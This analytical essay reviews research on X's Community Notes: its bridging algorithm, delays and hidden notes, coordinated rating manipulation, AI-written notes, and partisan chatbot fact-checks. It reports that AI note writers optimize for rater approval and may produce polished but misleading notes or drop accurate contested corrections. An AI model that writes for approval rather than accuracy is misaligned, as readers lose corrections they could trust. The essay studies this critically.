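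Now suppose the notes criticise one camp's candidate. The opposing camp approves 90 percent of the accurate notes and 60 percent of the inaccurate ones, while the candidate's supporters approve 10 percent and 1 percent. Now 9 percent of the accurate notes and 0.6 percent of the inaccurate ones win approval from both camps. The displayed notes are still about 94 percent accurate, but 91 percent of the accurate notes stay hidden. Someone who checked only the displayed notes would see no difference between the two subjects.

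The method fails in a different way if both camps believe the same myth, because shared biases don't cancel out. The camps might then approve a note that repeats the myth and reject one that corrects it.

The builders did not aim to display every true note. Keith Coleman, who runs the product, says in the interview that a correct note may not be worth displaying if it won't inform people, and that a note many readers consider unfair could reduce trust in the whole system. Baxter says a note can be only so useful when people who usually disagree can't agree on it.

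### How accurate are the displayed notes?

The best-known check of the notes' accuracy covers COVID-19 vaccines, a subject that divides Americans politically. In *Characteristics of X (formerly Twitter) Community Notes Addressing COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation* (2024), Matthew Allen and colleagues examined a sample of displayed notes about the vaccines and judged 97 percent of them accurate.

Another check of health notes, described in *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), was less favourable. An AI system tested notes for relevance and correctness. It disagreed with human raters about the relevance of 11.7 percent of the notes they had called helpful, and about the correctness of 14.0 percent. Some of those notes cited evidence that had little to do with their claims. The AI system may sometimes have been wrong, so these figures don't measure the notes' error rate, but they suggest that 97 percent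 may be too high for health notes in general.

Neither result shows how much the algorithm improves accuracy. If most of the notes people write are accurate, X could choose notes at random and most of those would be accurate too. To measure the algorithm's effect, researchers would need to check the hidden notes in the same way.

Raters also consider whether a note is complete, so a note can fail even if everything in it is true. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) looked at the reasons raters give for their ratings. When a claim was harder to check, they were slightly more likely to mark the note down for missing key points, but no more likely to call it incorrect.

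### What changed when X dropped the 84 percent rule

X switched to the bridging algorithm on 28 February 2022 and told contributors about the change in a banner. Bertani and colleagues compared the eight months before the switch with the seven months after. They estimated people's viewpoints by applying the bridging formula to the ratings from both periods.

Ratings were less polarized after the switch. The factors for both contributors and notes were less clearly split into two groups. The researchers also mapped which contributors approved or disapproved of each other's notes, and a measure of how neatly this network divided into two opposing camps fell from 0.740 to 0.649. Contributors became more critical of each other, with the share of negative relationships rising from 32 to 39 percent, but their criticism followed party lines less closely.

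Bertani and colleagues suggest that the extra criticism may have come from people trying to build a good rating record. A rater can justify "not helpful" by pointing to one obvious flaw, whereas justifying "helpful" requires checking that the sources support the note.

Polarization also fell among people who rated notes in both periods, so the drop wasn't due only to new raters, even though the number of raters roughly doubled. But the study had no comparison group that kept the old rule, so another change on the platform could have caused the drop.

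To find out whether the notes had improved, the researchers showed 160 of them, 80 from each period, to people outside the programme. Ten people judged whether each note was helpful. The later notes scored higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers picked the notes at random, whether or not X had approved them, so the test compares the notes people wrote in the two periods and doesn't show which rule chose better ones. It also measured helpfulness rather than accuracy.

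Less polarized ratings don't necessarily mean better judgment. In September 2022, X began scoring contributors on how often their ratings matched a note's final status. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that raters in the smaller camp then moved towards the larger one. The smaller camp's share of raters fell from 41.6 to 36.2 percent, and those who stayed in it had less distinct views than before. Controversial subjects also received relatively fewer notes.

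The researchers interpret this as strategic conformity. A contributor who expects an accurate but unpopular note to fail can protect their score by rating it "not helpful". Self-resolving markets create a similar incentive, because they pay traders for predicting the closing price even if that price is wrong. The new scoring may not be the only cause, because that autumn the programme also expanded to the whole United States and Elon Musk bought the company.

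### Notes work, but they arrive late

Adding a note to a post reduces its later reposts by an estimated 46.1 percent, but reduces reposts over the post's whole life by only 11.6 percent (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025, *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*). The two figures are consistent if about three-quarters of the reposts happen before the note appears.

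Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) estimated a larger effect in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*. Using data on 237,677 posts, they found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by an average of 62.0 percent and roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post. The University of Rochester reports a smaller effect on deletion from another study, in which authors were 32 percent more likely to delete a post if its note was public than if it stayed hidden.

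In early 2025, the median helpful note appeared 15 hours and 17 minutes after the original post, according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti. The median time from the note's submission was 4 hours and 47 minutes, which suggests that most of the delay comes before anyone submits the note. Bertani and colleagues estimate the half-life of reposts on X at about six hours, so a typical post has received most of its reposts by the time readers see a correction.

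Late notes on a small share of posts may have little effect on the platform as a whole. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, an early study of the programme, found no evidence that introducing it had reduced overall engagement with misleading posts. Correcting users also doesn't seem to reduce how often they post misleading content afterwards, according to *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026).

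Reposts and deletions show whether readers and authors respond to notes, not whether the notes are accurate. A mistaken note that people believed could also slow the spread of a true post.

### Most notes never appear

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that X publicly displayed 11.97 percent of notes that called a post misleading and had at least five ratings. X labelled 2.81 percent "not helpful" and never reached a decision on the other 85.22 percent, because too few people with differing viewpoints had rated them or because the raters disagreed.

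The share of notes that get published may be shrinking. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, report that it fell from 13.1 percent of all notes in March 2024 to 8.2 percent in May 2025. This could discourage volunteers from writing more notes. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) compared writers whose notes had just reached the display threshold with writers whose notes had just missed it. Writers whose notes were published went on to write more.

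Notes about elections do worse than others. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared them with all notes written between one month before each election and one week after it:

| Election | Election notes displayed | All notes displayed |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By comparison, X displayed 39 percent of notes about scams, frauds and impersonation, which no political party has a reason to defend.

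People may write worse notes about elections, so these figures don't prove that X is hiding accurate ones. A case from the Los Angeles mayoral primary of June 2026 is more direct evidence. Posts on X claimed that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate, had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late update to the count. In fact, the Associated Press feed had added the votes for one group of candidates a minute before it added those for Pratt's group. Pratt received 21,870 votes in the two updates, more than either main rival. County records showed this, and a federal prosecutor from the Trump administration publicly called the claim false.

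In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta (2026) found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes correctly said that the claim was false, and X displayed none of them. Most had plenty of ratings, but the raters had not reached a consensus.

The formula treats these notes like note A in the example. If one camp approves a note and the other rejects it, the intercept is low whether the note is a smear or a fact. The algorithm also withheld eight notes that defended the false claim, so it didn't spread the error. But readers saw no correction under the posts, nor any sign that the evidence was clear.

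In a study cited by Truong and colleagues, 74 percent of misleading posts for which someone had written an accurate note never displayed one. *The Trust-Consensus Paradox* (De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) examined false claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton. Only 10 percent of the widely shared claims in its sample received a visible note, and those notes took an average of 46 hours to appear.

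The same researchers estimated that about half of displayed notes concern "soft news" such as culture and lifestyle, but Coleman says in the interview that the vast majority of the notes people see deal with very controversial topics. Neither claim has strong support. The estimate comes from an AI classifier and a manual review of only 50 notes, and Coleman gives no figures. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti classed 65.2 percent of the posts that attracted proposed notes as political. The political share of displayed notes is probably lower, because notes on divisive political subjects are less likely than others to be displayed.

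### True posts can't get a note that confirms them

X's rules also prevent the public from seeing notes that confirm a surprising post is true. Contributors can write a note saying that a post is not misleading, but X shows it only to other raters.

Wack and Warren examined how often people doubt true posts. They collected 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to check in January and February 2026. Of the posts that Grok rated either true or false, it called 51.4 percent true. Contributors had written 2,981 notes confirming posts in the sample, but all of those notes stayed hidden. Only 3.3 percent of the posts displayed any note.

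Grok's verdicts are an imperfect measure of truth. In an earlier study that Wack and Warren cite, Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker on 57.9 percent of posts. The fact-checkers agreed with each other only slightly more often, on 59.3 percent. The share of true posts is therefore uncertain, but it is probably large enough to matter. Readers can't tell whether a post lacks a note because it is accurate, because nobody has checked it, or because the raters are deadlocked.

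### Notes that disappear

Some notes pass the test at first but later fail it. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, followed 43,782 displayed notes and found that 30.2 percent later disappeared. Notes were more likely to disappear if they were on posts about health or politics, or on posts by people with many followers. Notes on economics and science were more likely to last.

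More people see a note once it is displayed. The number of ratings immediately rose by 17.3 percent for notes that lasted and by 89.5 percent for notes that later disappeared. People who usually agreed with the writer became more favourable, while people who usually disagreed became less so. The new ratings were positive overall because the writer's opponents were a small minority. But extra support from the writer's own side does little to raise the intercept, so a few opposing ratings could outweigh it.

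Chuai and colleagues recalculated the notes' scores without the ratings that the writers' usual opponents gave after the notes were displayed. Scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared. The researchers conclude that partisan or strategic rating, rather than poor quality, explains much of the disappearance. They also found that these opponents tended to mark down even notes that cited reliable sources.

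The recalculation doesn't prove that the vanished notes were accurate. Removing critics' ratings would usually raise a note's score even if the critics were right. Some notes probably disappeared because new readers spotted real mistakes, which is a good reason to keep collecting ratings. Researchers would have to fact-check the vanished notes to find out which were accurate.

### When raters coordinate

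Raters who work together could try to hide an accurate note or get a bad one displayed. Truong and colleagues studied the hiding of accurate notes by running X's published algorithm on simulated ratings. They set each note's true helpfulness themselves, so they could count the algorithm's mistakes.

In simulations, the algorithm failed to publish many helpful notes even when every rater was honest. It missed only 1.3 percent of them when 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, but usually missed more than 40 percent when ratings were as sparse as they are on X. In some simulations with strongly polarized notes, nearly 80 percent of the notes it published were unhelpful, a much higher share than checks of real health notes would suggest.

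The researchers then added raters who deliberately marked down good notes from one side. These raters could hide nearly all the notes they targeted once they made up 5 to 20 percent of all raters, depending on how polarized the honest raters were and which notes those honest raters chose to rate. Notes from the other side were largely unaffected. About 1.15 million people had rated notes on X by mid-2025, so 5 percent would be nearly 58,000 people, though a campaign against a single note would need far fewer.

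Nobody knows how common coordinated rating campaigns are. Chuai and colleagues could not distinguish them from individual bias or ordinary partisan disagreement on X, because all three can produce the same burst of negative ratings.

In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite danger, that a group could make a poor note appear to have support from both camps. Several of the researchers work on Community Notes at xAI, which now owns X. The team tested the core formula on past data rather than on the live site, and found that a small coordinated group could push some weak notes over the threshold. The formula infers viewpoints from past ratings, so it can't distinguish real political opponents from people who imitate how they rate.

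X has defences besides the formula. It looks for groups of accounts with suspiciously similar ratings, recalculates scores without the most active raters, and requires "helpful" ratings from both sides. After this research, X also began recalculating each note's score using only ratings it had asked contributors to give. If that score differs too much from the ordinary one, X doesn't display the note. A group can choose which notes to target but has little control over whom X asks to rate them, so faking agreement becomes much harder. Selvam and colleagues acknowledge that some safeguards against manipulation can also slow the display of good notes.

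## What changed when AI models began writing the notes?

Until September 2025, only volunteers could write Community Notes. That month X opened an interface that lets developers connect AI writers. These propose notes, which are labelled as AI-written. People still rate the notes, and the bridging algorithm still determines which ones the public sees. Li, De and colleagues (2025) had recommended this division of labour a few months earlier in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, as a way to produce notes faster while people kept the final say.

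### How AI writers compete

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules for AI writers. Miller, Baxter and colleagues work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company that runs X and makes Grok. A volunteer can write about any post, but an AI writer has to choose from lists of posts that users have questioned, either by requesting a note or by asking Grok something like "is this true?" New AI writers get the shortest list, which has about 430 posts a day. They must also pass automated tests on 50 trial notes before raters see their work. Nearly all the links have to work, almost none of the notes may be abusive, and a small model has to predict that raters would find enough of them helpful.

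After that, the number of notes an AI writer may submit depends on its success rate:

success rate = (notes found helpful − notes found not helpful) / notes submitted

X calculates this from recent notes. The table follows from the published formula.

| Success rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

Volunteers average about 1.4 percent on a similar measure, which would allow an AI writer five notes a day. An AI writer can therefore write large numbers of notes only if raters like them much better than the average volunteer's.

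The formula also rewards writers for avoiding topics on which their notes rarely succeed. Suppose a writer succeeds with 25 percent of its notes on scams and 5 percent of its notes on party politics, and writes equal numbers of each. Its overall success rate is 15 percent, so it may submit 200 notes a day. If it wrote only about scams, its success rate would rise to 25 percent and it could submit 500.

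### Raters liked the AI notes, especially in the centre

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026. For each post, Grok searched for evidence, and then GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, decided whether to write a note. It declined about 36 percent of the time, usually because the post didn't seem misleading. The system submitted 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and volunteers wrote 1,332 on the same posts. Li and Bakker analysed 108,169 ratings of these notes by 42,521 people. The table shows the share of a note's ratings that were "helpful", averaged across notes.

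| Raters | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Centre | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

All three groups preferred the AI notes, but the gap was smallest on the right. Li and Bakker also fitted a statistical model that allows for some raters being stricter and some notes being better than others. On a scale where "not helpful" counts as 0 and "helpful" as 1, it puts the advantage of AI notes at

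advantage = 0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f²

Here f is the rater's factor, the bridging algorithm's measure of viewpoint, which is negative on the left and positive on the right. The advantage is 0.104 in the centre, 0.100 at a factor of −0.5 and 0.013 at +0.5. Beyond about +0.55 the advantage becomes negative, which suggests that strongly right-leaning raters preferred the human notes. However, a simple curve is least reliable at the extremes.

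The choice of sources may be one reason. The AI writer cited Reuters in 7.7 percent of its notes and the BBC in 4.2 percent. Volunteers cited Reuters in 1.6 percent of theirs and the BBC in 1.1 percent, and most often cited other posts on X. Right-leaning raters may trust those two outlets less, but Li and Bakker did not test this explanation.

The AI notes' advantage was also modest when the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post. In 71.0 percent of these cases, the person gave both notes the same rating. They rated the AI note higher in 15.8 percent and the human note higher in 13.2 percent.

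### Why the display rates point in opposite directions

Despite the better ratings, X displayed only 13.07 percent of Li and Bakker's AI notes, compared with 18.02 percent of the human notes. Timing explains much of the gap. The AI writer could not see a post until enough users had questioned it, and on posts with both kinds of note, 66.0 percent of the human notes came first. Earlier notes collect more ratings. The median human note had 51 ratings and the median AI note had 22, and the bridging algorithm penalizes large values, which holds down the scores of notes with few ratings. About half of the AI notes were also on posts that had no volunteer notes, and those posts may have attracted fewer raters.

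The gap almost disappears when the comparison is limited to AI and human notes with similar exposure. When a human note and an AI note on the same post appeared within an hour of each other, X displayed 21.6 percent of the AI notes and 22.8 percent of the human ones. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, it displayed 27.9 percent of the AI notes and 27.0 percent of the human ones. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

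The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) reports a large advantage for AI. R Street, a think tank that opposes government regulation of content moderation, studied 423,915 notes written between September 2025 and March 2026, including 31,464 from 24 AI writers.

| Subject | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Politics | 15.8% | 5.7% |
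| War and conflict | 13.2% | 7.1% |

R Street compared the AI notes with all volunteer notes, including those on posts that hardly anyone had seen, whereas AI writers work only on posts that users have already questioned. In Li and Bakker's sample, where volunteers and the AI writer covered many of the same posts, X displayed human notes at twice the rate that R Street found for all volunteers. The choice of posts could therefore account for much of the gap R Street found between AI and volunteer notes.

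The same problem affects the results for political notes. Those results would otherwise be very encouraging, because the bridging algorithm most often leaves readers without a correction when the subject is politics. AI writers labeled 39.4 percent of their notes, across all subjects, as dealing with manipulated media, compared with 13.3 percent for volunteers. Opposing camps may find it easier to agree that a photograph of a politician is fake than that the politician misused a statistic. To find out whether AI writers are better at bridging political divisions, researchers would have to compare AI and human notes on the same political claims.

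R Street also reports that, among notes on which the algorithm reached a decision, 88.8 percent of AI notes succeeded, compared with 68.5 percent of human notes. But these figures exclude every note on which the raters remained divided, so they provide little evidence about the most contested subjects.

### Writing for approval

All of these figures measure approval. Fact-checkers did not verify the AI notes in any of the three studies. Miller and colleagues cite the favourable 2024 check of vaccine notes, but that check predates the AI writers.

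Li and Bakker's study comes closest to checking accuracy, because raters who did not find a note fully helpful could say why. They marked AI notes as incorrect in 24.0 percent of these cases and human notes in 22.6 percent, which is not a significant difference. AI notes received fewer of these unfavourable ratings, so raters called them incorrect slightly less often overall. But raters may miss errors, especially in a well-written note with several links.

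A more common complaint was that the AI note wasn't needed. R Street found that raters gave this reason in 50.6 percent of the "not helpful" ratings of AI notes, compared with 42.4 percent for human notes. One AI note correctly stated that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, but the post was about what people had discussed there. Others corrected jokes. Many of the rejected notes were accurate but missed the point, so low approval doesn't necessarily mean a high error rate either.

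The largest AI writer, SpaceXAI's Community Writer, uses rater approval at almost every stage. One of its two writing models is a version of Grok that SpaceXAI trained on what raters had found helpful. Another model predicts whether raters will approve each draft. Other parts check evidence. For example, one filter compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited sources, so that a note claiming a video is old has to link to the same video.

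Li, De and colleagues, who included members of X's own team, warned that "highly polished but misleading notes" might win approval more easily. Whether this makes the displayed notes less accurate depends on how often the writers are wrong. In the earlier example of an uncontroversial subject, half of the proposed notes and about 94 percent of those approved by both camps were accurate. If more persuasive writing raised each camp's approval rate from 80 to 90 percent for accurate notes and from 20 to 50 percent for inaccurate ones, the accurate share of approved notes would fall to 76 percent. But if the AI writers also made fewer mistakes, so that 90 percent of the proposed notes were accurate, that share would be 97 percent. Only checking the notes themselves would show which case is closer to reality.

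Writing for approval can also reduce the number of corrections proposed. In four weeks of June 2026, the Community Writer drafted notes on 76,787 posts from its longest list but submitted notes on only 8,981 of them. It checks the ratings of its submitted notes every minute and may delete a note after as few as three ratings if the note looks unlikely to succeed. This saves volunteers' time, and many of the discarded drafts were probably poor. But an accurate correction that one camp would reject is also unlikely to succeed. In the Los Angeles mayoral primary, volunteers proposed 51 correct notes about the vote count, although X displayed none of them. A writer that predicts approval well might never have submitted those notes.

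### Half the notes from one writer

AI accounts took over much of the note writing within a year. In late 2025, Columbia Journalism Review reported that eight AI accounts were writing between 5 and 10 percent of the notes visible each day. By January 2026, the AI share had reached about 18 percent, according to Indicator's *Grok, is this true*. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reported that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 percent of the visible notes in the first three weeks of May.

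Eight accounts don't necessarily mean eight independent writers, because a developer can run several. Miller and colleagues report that the Community Writer alone produced 52 percent of the displayed notes in June:

| | Community Writer's share |
|---|---|
| Notes proposed | 41% |
| Notes displayed | 52% |
| Views of displayed notes | 55% |
| Ratings used | 22% |

The Community Writer succeeds partly because it is fast. When it and another writer both left notes on a post, its note came first 60 percent of the time. It also works from the longest list, which posts reach at a median age of about three hours, compared with ten hours for the shortest list. Rating has not sped up as much. R Street found that AI notes waited a median of 6.0 hours for a decision, compared with 6.3 hours for human notes.

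Formally, the Community Writer competes on equal terms. It uses the public interface and has the same quotas as other writers, and SpaceXAI has published its code. It submitted notes on roughly 1,400 posts a day, above the limit of 500 for one account, but Li and Bakker also ran several accounts. Other rules favour writers that are already ahead. A writer gets the longest list only after earning at least 100 more "helpful" verdicts than "not helpful" ones within 90 days, and 64 percent of the notes from the Community Writer's AI rivals still came from the shortest list. X also prohibits developers from using its content to train foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, so rivals may be unable to build an equivalent of the specially trained Grok.

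SpaceXAI therefore sets the rules, supplies the lists of posts and runs the leading entrant. The raters limit its power, since a note with an obvious party slant should fail, but they have less control over which posts it chooses. A writer could correct one party's falsehoods more often than the other's even if every note was accurate and both camps approved it. Mullainathan and Shleifer's newspapers slant their coverage in a similar way, by leaving facts out. R Street had already warned, when all the AI accounts together produced 13.9 percent of displayed notes, that a few operators could introduce a consistent bias.

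Another risk is that notes from the same writer are likely to share honest mistakes. Even Li and Bakker's writer, built at MIT around an OpenAI model, relied on Grok for its research. Some volunteers also rely on Grok, and 2.6 percent of the human notes in that study cited one of its posts. If a rater asks Grok to check a note that Grok wrote, it may repeat the same mistake.

### Notes that people and AI write together

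In February 2026 X introduced collaborative notes, which could in principle combine Grok's speed with volunteers' knowledge. An experienced note writer flags a post, Grok drafts a note, and contributors rate the draft and suggest changes. Grok then decides whether to revise it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter et al., 2026) covers all 19,146 versions of these notes written by early May, on 10,600 posts.

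The suggestions improved the notes. Final versions scored higher than first drafts, and notes that went through more revisions improved more. Challenges to a draft's main claim were among the most useful suggestions. Notes improved less after suggestions from people with strongly partisan rating histories. Grok adopted 37.7 percent of the suggestions that criticised a source, but only 1.2 percent of those that expressed a value judgment. About one suggestion in twenty objected to using AI for Community Notes at all.

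But only 1.8 percent of these notes earned the "helpful" status needed for public display, compared with 14.1 percent of ordinary AI notes and 9.0 percent of human notes over the same period. Part of the difference arises because each revision counts as a new note. Even so, at most about 3 percent of the posts could have had a collaborative note displayed.

The main problem seems to be a shortage of raters. The median collaborative note attracted five raters across all its versions, compared with 12 for an AI note and 23 for a human one. Each new version starts with no ratings, and only 40.9 percent of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second. The posts may also have been harder or less popular, since 76.5 percent had no other proposed notes. De and colleagues suggest carrying ratings over from one version to the next, adjusted for how the note has changed.

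### Are people giving up?

Volunteers might stop writing if AI does the work faster. The strongest evidence that AI reduces participation concerns Grok's direct replies to users, which began in March 2025, before the AI note writers arrived. Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used the three months before Grok's replies began to project how participation in Community Notes would have developed without them. Indicator reports that requests for notes, active contributors, notes and ratings all fell significantly over the next three months. Three months is a short time to establish a trend, and other changes on X that spring could have contributed.

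In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) analyzed 169,137 exchanges with Grok from the same spring and reached a different conclusion. People seldom asked Grok about the posts that received notes, and asking Grok about a post did not predict whether a correction followed. The researchers regard Grok as a complement to Community Notes. But they tracked posts rather than volunteers, so they could have missed people who stopped writing notes because Grok was already answering questions.

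R Street found that volunteers kept writing between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month while AI output grew, and concluded that AI was supplementing their notes without displacing them. R Street's data end in March 2026, before AI wrote half of the displayed notes, but later figures still show no collapse in participation. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, updated with data to June 2026, reports that around 40,000 people write at least one note a month, roughly the same number as in late 2024.

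However, the public may be seeing fewer notes written by volunteers. According to Miller and colleagues, the number of notes displayed each day rose by 86.0 percent between the start of September 2025, when volunteers wrote them all, and September 2026. If the Community Writer still produced 52 percent of them, everyone else produced 48 percent of 1.86 times the original number, which is about 11 percent fewer notes than before. The fall for volunteers would be larger because "everyone else" includes other AI writers. This estimate is rough because it applies a share from June to a total from September.

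AI may not have caused this fall. The share of notes that earn "helpful" status has been declining since May 2024, more than a year before the first AI writer. New volunteers were also becoming less likely to stay. About 40 percent of those who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023 were still writing a year later, compared with 34 percent of those who started in the first half of 2024. It is also unclear whether volunteers leave because their notes go unseen. The updated study finds no clear evidence that having a first note displayed makes people more likely to write another, which casts doubt on its earlier finding that publication encourages writers.

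Miller and colleagues see AI writers and volunteers as complementary. Among posts with a displayed note, 42 percent had no note from a volunteer and 30 percent had none from an AI writer. They take the 42 percent as a sign that volunteers were satisfied with the AI notes and saw no need to write their own. Some volunteers may instead have arrived too late, or decided that competing with a faster writer was pointless.

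Losing raters would do more damage than losing writers, because no one else judges the notes. R Street proposes adding AI raters, trained on past human ratings to represent different political viewpoints, and giving their ratings less weight than people's. That would ease the shortage of raters, but the models would have to disagree as real opponents do. In Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 experiment, giving GPT-4o a description of a human judge's politics and beliefs did not make it agree with that person more often. Training on actual ratings might work better, but if AI raters representing opposing viewpoints shared a misconception, they could together approve a false note.

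## Are rival chatbots dividing into partisan camps?

X users who doubt a post can tag a chatbot in a reply and ask whether the post is true, rather than wait for a Community Note. In 2025 they could ask either Grok or Perplexity, an AI search engine from another company. If Republicans ask one and Democrats ask the other, and each side gets the answer it hoped for, chatbots will have divided along partisan lines, as newspapers do in Mullainathan and Shleifer's theory.

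In a polarized equilibrium, chatbots would slant in opposite directions, and no company could gain by moving towards the other camp.

### Who asks Grok and who asks Perplexity

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected all 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that X users made to the two bots between February and September 2025. The requests were mainly about politics, economics and current events, and they made up 7.6 percent of all interactions with the bots. According to Indicator, "@grok is this true?" was the most common message that people sent Grok in its first six months on the site.

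People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Both bots worked on X, so the politics of X's users as a whole can't explain the difference. Musk's reputation may be part of the reason.

The choice of bot mattered less than this sorting suggests. The two bots agreed on 52.6 percent of the posts they both rated. On 13.6 percent, they contradicted each other outright, with one calling a claim true and the other calling it false. On the remaining third, at least one bot presumably gave a verdict in between. Some contradictions would occur even if neither bot had a political bias, because unreliable fact-checkers often make different mistakes.

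Both bots also rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones. Republicans who chose Grok hoping for more favorable ratings would often not have gotten them. This doesn't prove that the bots are biased against Republicans. Renault and colleagues note that studies using professional fact-checkers and ordinary raters found the same difference.

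The researchers compared the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 percent, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0 percent of the time. The gap between the bots and the humans was statistically significant, but 100 posts are too few to show which bot was better. Versions of Grok that the researchers queried through the developer interface did about as well as the humans, so the public version on X was apparently less reliable than xAI's technology allowed.

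In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, reading a bot's fact-check improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do. But when the researchers named the bot, reactions split along party lines for Grok and not for Perplexity. A bot's brand can therefore weaken the effect of a correct answer.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results about which political side AI fact-checks influence. The University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes a two-country study in which AI fact-checks worked mostly on progressives. Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, found that AI fact-checks could discourage Republicans from sharing false posts by other Republicans more effectively than traditional methods.

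### Most people use something else

People who ask bots for fact-checks on X are a small and unusual part of the public. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026), 44 percent of US adults had ever used ChatGPT as of February 2026, compared with 24 percent for Gemini, 17 for Microsoft's Copilot, 14 for Meta AI, 8 for Grok and 6 for Claude. Even if every Grok user were a Republican, most Republicans would never have used Grok. ChatGPT almost certainly has millions of users in each party.

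Because the shares in the survey add up to more than 100 percent, many people must use more than one chatbot. They could usefully compare answers, but only if the chatbots slant in different directions.

### Both parties see a lean to the left

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left lean in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, and Republicans saw the lean as stronger.

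Raters perceived the most slant in OpenAI's models, four times as much as in Google's, which on average they could not distinguish from neutral. xAI's models came second, although the company advertises its commitment to unbiased answers. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that in a later round of tests, which covered models released by late summer 2025, Grok had become the most left-leaning of the major models and only Gemini still scored as neutral.

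This method measures perceived slant, and people might see a true statement as slanted if it embarrasses their side. The researchers reduced this problem by choosing questions with no clear right answer, such as whether to abolish the death penalty. Because of that choice, their results don't show that the models are wrong about anything.

They don't show a partisan split either. If every product leans left, a Republican who switches from one to another is treated much the same, and a user who compares several may mistake their agreement for neutrality. Competition hasn't removed the lean or divided the audience.

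The raters also judged the answers' quality. Republicans rated Republican-slanted answers higher than Democrats did, and Democrats rated Democratic-slanted answers higher than Republicans did, but all groups rated unslanted answers highest. Their taste for confirmation, in Mullainathan and Shleifer's terms, seems weak. But rating answers to a stranger's question in a survey is different from choosing a product to use every day, and other researchers have found that users prefer models that share their beliefs.

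### What happened to the conservative alternatives

If many customers dislike chatbots with a left-wing slant, a company could try to win them with a right-wing one. Gab, a right-wing social network, offers a chatbot called Arya, and President Trump's network, Truth Social, offers one called Truth Search. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* compares both with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Meta's Llama on two political quizzes. The Political Compass Test measures how far someone agrees with 62 statements. Pew's typology quiz sorts people into groups ranging from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative". The researchers asked each chatbot every question three times and used its most common answer.

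Arya was the most conservative chatbot on the Political Compass Test and scored at the far right on Pew's quiz. It also gave inconsistent answers to 42.5 percent of the questions and sometimes scrambled the words of the options. Truth Search scored on the left in both quizzes, even though it cited only a few outlets, all of them conservative. It runs on Perplexity, so the same search engine serves Truth Social's audience and the mostly Democratic users who asked Perplexity for fact-checks on X.

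Grok had moved to the right on the Political Compass Test since an earlier researcher's tests, but Pew's quiz still classed it as an "establishment liberal". Musk has intervened directly in its answers. In July 2025, a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk apologised and promised to fix the answer in the morning. The next day, a new version named low birth rates instead.

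Changing Grok's overall political slant proved harder. FlowingData (2025) describes a New York Times test that asked successive versions of Grok the questions from an ideology survey. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved more than half of Grok's answers to the right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

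The Washington Post ran a larger comparison in June 2026. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, describes how the newspaper put questions from the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall to six models, with a limit of 30 words per answer. A reporter then recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* give the detailed results:

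| Model | Only left-leaning | Only right-leaning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
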